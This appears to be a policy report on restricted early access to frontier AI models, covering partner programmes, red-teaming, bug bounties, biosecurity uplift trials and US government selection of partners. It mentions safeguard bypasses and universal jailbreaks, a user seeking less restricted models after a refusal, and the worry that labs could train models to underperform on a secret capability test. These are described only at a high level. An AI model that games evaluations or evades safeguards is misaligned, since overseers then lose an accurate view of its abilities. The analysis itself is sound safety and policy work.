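| Model version | Unreleased or restricted, with fewer filters | Pre-release, with filters on or off | Usually public, with filters on |
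| Who takes part | Organisations the developer chooses | Staff, contractors and government testers | Anyone, or applicants the developer accepts |
| Incentive | Safer products and free or discounted use | Pay or public duty | A reward for success |
| Timing | Before the public has comparable access | Usually before launch, with a deadline | Usually after launch, often with no end date |
| Who sees the result | The partner and the software's maintainers | The developer; others may get a summary | The developer; an NDA may bind the finder |
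| What it can change | Vulnerable software | The release decision and the safeguards | Safeguards already in use |
| Typical blind spot | Software nobody in the programme scans | Failures outside the set tasks or beyond the deadline | Abilities behind the filters, and failures that earn no reward |

Red-team exercises are the best of the three for measuring a model's ability, because testers can switch the safeguards off and give several models the same task. Partner programmes add evidence from real software, but that evidence is harder to compare because every partner has different code and staff. A bug bounty reveals an ability only when somebody gets past the filters.

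A developer can test safeguards through red-team exercises or bounties, or through partners if it gives them the filtered model. Only partner programmes provide much evidence about readiness, because partners have to get their patches written and installed. Even then, partners learn only about their own systems and the projects they scan, not about other organisations, such as a hospital that has yet to install an update.

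Much of the argument over Fable 5 came from people answering different questions. Officials worried about the model's underlying ability. Anthropic talked about what had got through the safeguards. Moussouris and the open letter's signatories worried about readiness, because defenders would have to repair software without one of their best tools. All of them could have been right about their own question and still disagreed about the shutdown.

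### Substitutes or complements

Two methods are substitutes if doing more of one makes up for doing less of the other, and complements if each makes the other more useful. Red-team exercises and bounties can be either, depending on how the developer scopes them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a red team misses 30% of the serious failures within its scope and a bounty with the same scope misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both miss 12% of those failures. But suppose also that 20% of all serious failures lie outside the scope. The developer then misses:

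20% + (80% × 12%) = 29.6%

The developer could add a third group of testers who work within the same scope and miss half of the failures in it. That would cut the total share of failures missed to 20% + (80% × 6%) = 24.8%. Or it could keep the two original groups and widen their scope so that only 10% of failures fall outside it. If the groups remained as good at finding in-scope failures, the total would fall to 10% + (90% × 12%) = 20.8%, and the developer would not have to pay for a third group.

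In practice, testers who know the same techniques tend to miss the same failures, so a third group would add even less. Before Fable 5's launch, the bounty and much of the red-team work focused on universal jailbreaks, so they were largely substitutes for each other. More hours of either would have been a poor way to look for Amazon's bypass.

Neither red-team exercises nor bug bounties can replace a partner programme, because finding a jailbreak does not repair any software. But the results of one method can improve another. Red-team results help a developer decide whether it can release a model widely or should limit it to partners. Partners' experience can help in grading a jailbreak. An attacker gains little from a jailbreak if partners have already repaired the flaws the model would find, but it is much more serious if thousands of those flaws are still open.

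Stricter filters also make partner programmes and verified-user access more valuable, because defenders without such access can do less with the model. After Anthropic's July repair, a security team with only the public version of Fable 5 had more reason to apply for Mythos. A developer that tightens its filters in response to red-team or bounty reports should therefore expand verified access at the same time, or the filters that protect the public from attackers will also hinder defenders.

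The methods can also interfere with each other. The June order interrupted partners' access for two weeks because of a weakness in the public product, which the partners had nothing to do with. Partners may also hesitate to report the next bypass if they think the government will respond by taking away the model they use.

All three methods have trouble with an attacker who uses another developer's model. However well Anthropic tests and repairs Fable 5's safeguards, it cannot stop anyone from asking Kimi K2.7 to find the same flaws. Within a day of the shutdown, the Chinese developers Zhipu (Z.ai) and Moonshot AI had released new open-weight models, according to the newsletter writer aicentral in *Investor and Informant*. The US order could not restrict those models. A red team can test a rival's model to find out how urgent the danger is, but it cannot make the rival improve its safeguards.

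Once a hospital has installed the patch for a flaw, an attacker cannot use that flaw, whichever model found it. Because partner programmes lead to patches, they are the only one of the three methods that can protect people from other developers' models. They do not protect a hospital if nobody scanned its software or its staff have not installed the patch. An attacker with a capable open-weight model could break into such a hospital even if Fable 5's safeguards were perfect.

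## Biological and chemical risks, where no patch exists

Partner programmes work for software because its owner can fix a flaw and send the fix to all its users. If a model helped someone make a biological or chemical weapon, the weapon would exploit ordinary human physiology, which nobody can fix in this way. The available defences would be vaccines, drugs, detectors, protective equipment and controls on materials.

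Most of these defences take far longer to prepare than a patch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the usual time from finding a drug's biological target to US approval at 10 to 15 years. Emergency work can be much faster. The first covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. That is still about five times the 63 days that Glasswing's first partners had before Fable 5, and the vaccine makers knew which virus they were fighting, while people preparing for a future attack have to guess what it will involve.

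A model can shorten only part of drug development. If, hypothetically, a drug took 12 years to develop, including four years of early laboratory research, a model that halved the laboratory research would still leave ten years. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that much of the remaining delay has more to do with policy and operations than with science.

### Which premises survive

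The argument for a head start rests on the assumption that attackers will soon get an equal model. They are about as likely to get one for biology as for software, but they would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Anthropic has warned that materials are becoming less of an obstacle, as made-to-order DNA gets cheaper and standard laboratory equipment is easy to buy.

A developer can also test whether its model adds anything to what attackers already have. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether an unreleased version of Reflection's Beam gave novices more help in planning a biological weapon than an existing model, Kimi K3. If Beam gave no more help, withholding it would protect hardly anyone. But the trial covered a single agent, involved no laboratory work and did not produce statistically significant results, so it could not support that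 conclusion on its own.

The assumption that defenders can finish their work first fails for drugs and vaccines. It is more reasonable for defences that work against many diseases, such as outbreak monitoring, and for software defences, such as programs that screen DNA orders. Defenders could improve some of these in months.

Secrecy matters more for biological and chemical risks than for software flaws, and it has to last longer. A leaked software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users install the patch, but instructions for a weapon stay dangerous.

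Delay is also harder to justify, because no repair will end it. Anthropic could hope to release Mythos-class cyber abilities more widely once important software was more secure. For biology, a developer has to wait for better safeguards or restrict access indefinitely, and medical researchers outside the programme go without the model in the meantime. Early access for selected users therefore tends to become verified-user access with no end date.

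### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order are the closest biological counterparts of Glasswing's large suppliers. They can compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones, check who the customer is, and refuse or investigate suspicious orders.

Early access to a model could help here much as it does in Glasswing. A screening company could use the model to look for dangerous orders that its software would miss, then update the software before the model's public release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards for biological AI, includes privileged access to frontier models among its proposed priorities, along with automated screening for access to biological tools and AI-assisted monitoring for pathogens.

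But screening protects people differently from a patch. A hospital that installs a patch is safer even if other hospitals don't, whereas a single DNA manufacturer that doesn't screen orders can leave everyone exposed, including the customers of manufacturers that do. Screening also does nothing about chemical weapons, or about biological materials obtained in other ways.

### Access for life scientists

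Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that beneficial and harmful work can look the same, since making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. On 7 August the company loosened the filters, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The change helped patients and doctors most. Fable 5 still blocked professional biology and drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said the company had enrolled the first participants in a programme, built with the US government, that would give life scientists Mythos-class models instead.

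That route is now open to applicants, and OpenAI has several of its own:

| Scheme | Who may use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life-science professionals and organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Approved organisations; US university laboratories apply separately | A model specialised for life sciences |
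| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's general models for biological work |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense Program | Selected developers of defensive tools | Free use of GPT-Rosalind |

OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to US companies in April 2026 and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. An applicant must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in a secure environment. A subscription does not include access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

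The biodefence scheme is most like Glasswing because its purpose is also to prepare defences. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites work on outbreak monitoring, models of how outbreaks spread, new medical treatments and non-drug measures. In May, Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that the company had also offered US federal agencies early access to GPT-Rosalind.

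These schemes are all far too new to have produced an approved drug, and the published results are mostly test scores. In one test, OpenAI and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics gave GPT-Rosalind unpublished genetic sequences and asked it to predict their function. The best of its ten attempts beat more than 95% of earlier scores by human experts. Taking the best of ten overstates the model's performance unless a scientist can identify the best attempt without testing them all.

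Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the general model Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards. For this kind of work, a scientist may therefore gain almost as much from permission to use the general model without safeguards as from access to the strongest model. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who runs Anthropic's life-sciences work, said in Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* that for some time the final test would be "in real lab work".

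Checking an applicant's identity and employer doesn't show what the person intends to do. *BioTIER* (2026), which proposes a test of when models should refuse biology requests, lists this among the obstacles to verified access, along with shared passwords, impersonation and uneven oversight between institutions. One of five biology cases Anthropic disclosed in September involved a user affiliated with a military research institute. After Claude refused to help with a proposal for risky research, the user tried to reach less restricted models through virtual private networks (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). A scheme relying on institutional affiliation alone might have admitted that user.

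### Tools that cannot refuse

Besides chatbots, biologists use models trained on genetic or protein sequences to generate new designs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that these models do not represent a user's intent and cannot refuse a request. Most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model.

*BioFirewall* (2026) turns proposals from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, into working software around such a tool:

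1. The software screens the request and the resulting design for danger.
2. It weighs the danger against the user's verified level of access. Some designs stay blocked at every level.
3. It attaches a signed record of the decision to the design.
4. It looks across a user's requests for a dangerous project split into harmless-looking parts.

A DNA manufacturer could in principle check the signature in step 3 before filling an order. But the software only provides an interface for a verification service, which somebody still has to run. The software also can't reliably detect new ways of disguising a design. If a tool's weights are public, a user can run the tool without this software.

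Another proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), would keep the most hazardous training data in secure research environments, where approved people can work with it and reviewers check what leaves. This could limit what future open-weight models learn, but it comes too late for data that is already public.

### How much models help novices

The case for all these restrictions depends on uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do with an ordinary internet search. The largest public laboratory trial of uplift is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

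For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours each weekday in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks that together resembled a sensitive biological workflow.

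Few people succeeded, four with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). The models' clearest benefit was in growing cells, which 68.8% of people with models managed and 55.3% of those without, though chance could explain that gap. People with models also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a model makes success less likely) to 2.62.

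The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder.

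Novices did much better when the work stayed on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

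The two results are compatible, because a correct written answer doesn't teach someone how to keep cells alive. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video shows how to carry out each step by hand. The models also often gave wrong details in the most technical task, and a novice could not easily spot the errors. This is good evidence that tests on a computer overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory.

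The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Anthropic wrote in August that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. A developer deciding how to release such a model can't rely on a trial of models more than a year older.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), covered planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compared non-experts who had only internet search with non-experts who had a model from the start. A further comparison followed people who wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Some of the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced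 teacher with a doctorate, but the study confirmed a material improvement in plans only for radiological weapons. A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without making a plan much better than one made with internet search alone.

### Why so little can be published

Unlike a patched software flaw, a biological finding may never become safe to publish. Although their main result was reassuring, Hong and colleagues published only after an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security had weighed the risks and authorised publication.

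Partners' results are hard to check. In its September report on biology, Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and institutions, saying that exposure could harm legitimate research, and shared its findings privately with governments and other organisations. Business Standard noted that some people were sceptical of the report, and outsiders have little evidence to judge it by. A partner who discovers that a model can help with a new kind of harm also has no maintainer to report it to. Governments and DNA manufacturers may be able to act on the finding, but they can't remove the underlying weakness.

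Bounties have a similar problem, because a developer can block a reported jailbreak but cannot take back the answers the entrant has already obtained. This is a good reason for the confidentiality agreements and vetting in the biology bounties, and it means a developer cannot safely invite everyone to try.

Expert red-team exercises avoid some of these problems, because a few specialists can judge confidentially, before release, whether a model's answers are accurate and dangerous. They are also quick, whereas the laboratory trial took eight weeks and its results came out almost six months later. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the trial ended. Developers are unlikely to run such a trial for every launch.

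Red-teaming can be fast and secret, but Gupta and colleagues argue that while it can prove a dangerous ability exists, it can't show on its own whether non-experts in general would gain from it. A specialist may get a dangerous answer because they know what to ask and can spot the mistakes. Slower controlled trials are therefore still needed to check the experts' judgments. *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

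## Who chooses the partners

Whenever a developer restricts a model, somebody has to decide who gets it. Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners by name. In the verified-user schemes that followed, people apply, and the answer depends mostly on checks of their identity and purpose. Since June 2026 US officials have also had a say. Each way of choosing has its own strengths and leaves out different people:

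| | Developer | Identity check | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understands the model, but sees other companies' systems only from outside | Establishes who applicants are, not how many people depend on them | Has intelligence about attackers and an overview of national infrastructure |
| Accountability | Contracts and reputation; no duty to explain a refusal | Published rules that apply to every applicant | Courts, legislators and records laws, unless the process is secret |
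| Speed | Fast for dozens of partners, slow for thousands | Days | About two weeks to readmit the first US organisations in June |
| Conflict of interest | Customers, investors and competitors | The developer still writes the rules and sells the access | Agencies want the model themselves, and officials may favour allies |
| Who is left out | Small organisations and those the developer doesn't know | People without accepted documents or an employer to vouch for them | Foreign organisations |

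Identity checks are the best way to handle large numbers of applicants. Anthropic aims to decide within two days whether someone qualifies for the lowest tier of its Cyber Verification Program. But a check that admits everyone who passes cannot give a supplier of power-grid software priority over a games company. It also gives defenders a head start only if attackers fail it, and some attackers have genuine documents and respectable employers. Identity checks therefore suit later stages of a release better than the first weeks of access to a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview.

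Government officials have interests of their own. The National Security Agency, which has a central role in the US arrangements, protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones to gather intelligence. A model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both jobs, so the agency could be tempted to keep some flaws secret. Officials can also be in a dispute with a developer. In April the White House was negotiating to use Mythos Preview in federal agencies while the government was trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

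### The case against private selection

A developer that chooses partners can favour the companies that pay it. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had often included major enterprise customers among their partners. Amazon, a Glasswing launch partner, also invested in Anthropic and resold its models.

None of this proves favouritism, because makers of operating systems and cloud services would be near the top of any neutral list. Anthropic might have picked much the same eleven launch partners without a commercial motive. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic has not published the names of the organisations it turned down.

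The choice of partners also affects competition between other companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could search their own products for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview while most of their competitors had to wait for a comparable public model. A customer comparing security firms might reasonably prefer one with early access, even if a rival would have used the model just as well.

Small and foreign defenders tend to wait longest. All eleven launch partners are based in the United States, and the first large group from other countries joined eight weeks later. Even curl, which has billions of installations, still lacked its promised access weeks after its founder signed a contract.

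Defenders of the short list reply that a developer with little time should admit the organisations where each admission does the most good. That depends on more than size:

gain from admitting a partner = people who depend on its software × (chance of fixing a serious flaw in time with the model − chance without it)

In an invented example, 100 million people depend on a cloud company that has an 80% chance of fixing the flaw without the model and a 90% chance with it. Admitting the company protects 10 million more people on average. Another supplier, which makes water-treatment software, has 15 million people depending on it, and the model raises its chance from 10% to 60%. Admitting that small supplier protects 7.5 million more people on average. The cloud company still comes first, but admitting it protects only a third more people, even though nearly seven times as many depend on it.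 Anthropic's published estimate, that an attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people, doesn't include how much the model improves each partner's chance of fixing the flaw.

Security is a better reason for keeping the list short. If each partner independently has a 0.5% chance of letting unauthorised people use the model, the chance that at least one does so is 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. A small utility with no security staff would probably be riskier than the average partner. Anthropic can reduce this risk by giving such organisations scan results without direct use of the model, as it began to do in August.

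Anthropic widened access in June and again in October. By then, comparable public models were already out or only days away, so the later users got a useful tool but little or no head start.

These replies support starting with a short list. They don't show that a developer should draw it up alone or keep its reasons private.

### The order of 2 June

The US government was testing unreleased models before it took a role in choosing partners. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had voluntary testing agreements with five developers, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic under the Biden administration. The others followed in May 2026. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials were not blocking releases, although their reviews could influence when and how a model was released. The Trump administration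 had also renegotiated Anthropic's 2024 agreement, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026).

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that added national security agencies to this process. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* identifies the classified evaluation as the main addition to the earlier agreements. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a sequence:

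1. Officials develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
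4. The developer and the government work together to select the partners who get early access. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set this up. It contains no criteria for a trusted partner beyond those aims, and no procedure for cases where the developer wants to admit an organisation and officials don't.

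The government's 30 days come before the partners' access, so they could shorten the partners' head start. Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview for 116 to 146 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. If a government review had delayed their access by 30 days and Z.ai had kept to its timetable, they would have had 86 to 116 days. An earlier draft would have allowed the government 90 days, which could have used up most of the head start. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). A developer can avoid some of the loss by offering the government the model while still finishing its own tests.

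The order also includes some help for organisations that private selection tends to miss. The Department of Homeland Security has to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Officials were also to look for existing grants that could support people developing AI to detect flaws. Those grants would do little for the maintainers and reviewers who are short of time to check and repair flaws.

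#### The promise not to license models

The order's section on frontier models ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Insurance Journal (2026) described this as creating the licensing regime the order had disclaimed.

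Strictly, the two are compatible. The promise means only that officials cannot use that section of the order as authority to require licences, and it doesn't prevent them from using powers they have under other laws. Another clause keeps anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so an organisation that officials leave off a partner list can't use the order to challenge that decision.

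A developer deciding whether to volunteer also has to consider the possible consequences of refusing. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, an analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden, found no penalties for refusing but warned that companies that refuse may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners themselves. That could matter to Google and Microsoft, which develop models and also received early access to Anthropic's.

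### The GPT-5.6 Sol preview

Officials influenced the choice of partners before the framework existed. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he would allow "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The same day, OpenAI introduced its new general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group instead of the public.

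OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government asked for the limit and that OpenAI shared the partners' participation with officials. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had "approved" the partners, which would give it a much larger role. OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether officials could reject a partner. The announcement did not list the partners. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 had access through Amazon's Bedrock service, but OpenAI also offered the model directly, so the total may have been higher.

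The government had some reason for caution. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, while using about a third as many output tokens. But OpenAI had rated Sol below its "Critical" level for cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete exploit on its own.

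OpenAI objected to making such previews the long-term default because they keep the best tools from users, including defenders and partners abroad. It accepted this preview as the quickest route to a wide release. The administration cleared that release on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

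The preview lasted 12 days before the government cleared the wider launch, which gave partners little time to prepare. OpenAI also wanted to learn whether its safeguards interrupted legitimate work, so the preview was partly a product trial. The preview is better evidence of the government's influence over a launch than of the benefits of early access for defenders.

### Did officials take over the lists?

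In July CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. One person also said that future partner programmes would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, and told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

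The denial is hard to reconcile with the events of June, when Lutnick decided who could use Mythos 5 and OpenAI waited for clearance before launching Sol. But CNBC's only evidence for a permanent approval rule was one anonymous source. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) went further than the evidence by presenting government control of the lists as an established fact.

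Later events suggest that partners do not generally need government approval. When Anthropic opened the Mythos models to wider applications in October, it reserved joint review with the government for its highest tier. It promised decisions within two days on the lowest tier, which would be hard to do if officials had to approve every user. Officials may still have more influence over the first partners for a new model, when access is most valuable.

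#### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

CNBC's report linked the approval of partners to Gold Eagle, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the White House had announced on 14 July. The June order had called for a clearinghouse within 30 days, so the announcement was 12 days late.

According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), AI companies, security firms and operators of services such as utilities and banks use Gold Eagle to coordinate their searches for software flaws. Engineers from industry and government then check the flaws, decide which are most urgent and work on fixes. Coordination could save a lot of effort if several partners would otherwise scan the same open-source library and report the same flaw to its maintainers.

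The order does not give the clearinghouse a role in selecting partners. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* treats Gold Eagle and the review of new models as separate processes, and the order puts them in separate sections. But the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security are involved in both, so the same officials may discuss flaws and partners with the same companies.

The White House declined to name the participating companies when it launched Gold Eagle. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that it also hadn't said which agency would run the daily work or how it would protect sensitive data. The omission about data protection is more serious, since a central collection of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker.

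### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework for reviewing models by the August deadline and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, only participating companies were to see the details.

Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that present a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. It appears to leave out open-weight models. Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. They then keep it in a high-security environment, record in detail who uses it, and limit their own employees'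 access.

Those limits, if strict, could hinder safety work. Anthropic's staff were still strengthening Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch and needed to use the model to do it. A review that locked such staff out for 30 days would either delay the launch or leave the safeguards weaker.

#### What secrecy protects

Officials have good reason to keep the test itself secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them and avoid the "covered" label. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that labs might try to "game" benchmarks to get around regulation (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Attackers could also use a detailed list of tasks and results to learn which operations are now worth attempting with a model.

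This argument justifies much less secrecy than the administration has imposed. The order requires the test to be classified, but not the framework. Officials could publish the rules for choosing partners, the time limits and a way to complain about a decision without revealing any test questions. If naming partners would make them targets for anyone trying to steal the model, officials could release the names after early access ends. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes some of its results while keeping the test material private.

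Secrecy is also a weak defence against gaming, because the order allows officials to share their assessments with developers, who have the strongest reason to game the test. Independent researchers might notice that a threshold was too high or too low, but they can't examine it unless officials choose to include them.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports their concern that secrecy strengthens the largest laboratories while others must guess the rules. Smaller and open-source developers had mostly been absent from the August discussions. A small developer that hasn't seen the framework can still build a model, but it doesn't know what the review will cover, so it can't plan a launch date around it.

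The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worries about political favouritism: officials could, for example, grant early access to one party's national committee before an election and refuse the other's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but if the list stayed secret, the public would have no way to find out. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, told Nolan that the government was creating a "de facto licensing regime".

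#### Since September

Hale (2026) reported on 3 September, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for records of the framework. The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote that they only "very partly" revealed the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by early November officials had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

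Developers have been using the process in the meantime. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI submitted its Astra model and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review "productive". Outsiders can't check his assessment, because neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or even confirm that a review took place.

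On 29 September the White House and six companies signed a separate voluntary agreement on safety policies, audits and outside evaluations. President Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. These commitments may make developers easier to check, but they don't settle who should receive a model early because they concern the companies' own controls.

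### Foreign governments

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security received Mythos through Glasswing just over a week before the June export-control order, according to BetaKit. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations. BetaKit asked the company and the centre whether Canadian organisations had access again, but had received no answer by publication.

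The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was reportedly among the organisations Anthropic added in early June, but there appears to be no public account of whether it kept or regained access. In August Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner under the new framework. The EU declined to comment, and the British government did not reply.

Britain had more success getting access for testing. Its AI Security Institute was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, less than four weeks after the controls ended. But permission to test a model's capabilities doesn't necessarily let a government use it to search hospital or railway software for flaws.

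The June directive treated every foreign defender alike. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered even cyber defenders from partner countries. US officials could argue that each foreign partner is another place the model might leak from, and that they have less power to punish a careless agency abroad. These are reasons to set security conditions, but they don't justify such a blanket rule.

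Excluding foreign defenders also harms Americans, because both rely on much of the same software. If a Canadian agency had found a flaw in a library that US hospitals use, a single fix from the library's maintainers could have protected both countries. Governments can share such findings without sharing a model, as Calif did when it warned the Five Eyes intelligence agencies about its Java flaw. But a government that only receives warnings can't choose which of its own systems to search first.

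According to Brookings, the June directive strengthened foreign governments' ambitions for "AI sovereignty", meaning control over the AI systems their countries depend on. An agency that has lost a defensive tool overnight has good reason to want one it can run on its own machines, even if that model is somewhat weaker.

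## Whether other AI developers can run the same kind of programme

A government that wants to run a defensive model on its own machines will usually need one with open weights. Publishers of such models have begun to copy parts of Project Glasswing, but they lose control of a model once they publish it, and some have far less money than Anthropic.

A pre-release partner programme needs:

1. control over the weights, so that nobody outside the programme can run the model
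2. a way to recognise a dangerous ability before release
3. partners whom the developer can trust and whose software matters
4. staff to vet those partners and help them use the model
5. enough money to forgo sales while the partners work
6. some assurance that rivals won't release an equal model first

No developer can supply the last of these alone. The other five depend on the kind of developer:

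| | Rich closed lab | Cloud company | Small closed lab | Open-weight publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over weights | Yes | Yes, for its own models | Yes, though often on rented computers | Only until publication |
| Recognising the ability | Own testers and government institutes | Own testers and government institutes | Mostly outside testers | Varies, and it can't recall a model it misjudged |
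| Trusted partners | Has to recruit them | Has many among its customers | Knows few | Knows many open-source projects |
| Staff | Yes | Yes | Few | Varies |
| Money to wait | Yes | Yes, from its other businesses | Perhaps for weeks | Alibaba has it, Z.ai has much less |

### Closed labs and cloud companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all run programmes, so a rich company can meet the first five conditions. Recognising a dangerous ability is still difficult. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the jailbreak scale, has a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that it can be hard to set thresholds for those risks and test models against them.

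A lab can at least plan ahead. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, told a US House subcommittee that the skills of the spring 2026 models should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had extrapolated the trend on a software engineering test and forecast a score of 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%. If trends remain this informative, a lab can start vetting partners months before it finishes a model.

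A cloud company already knows its business customers and has contracts with them, which gives it a start on vetting. It can also run a programme on another developer's behalf, as AWS did when it offered Mythos Preview to Glasswing participants. A small lab could pay a cloud company for secure hosting and some of the vetting.

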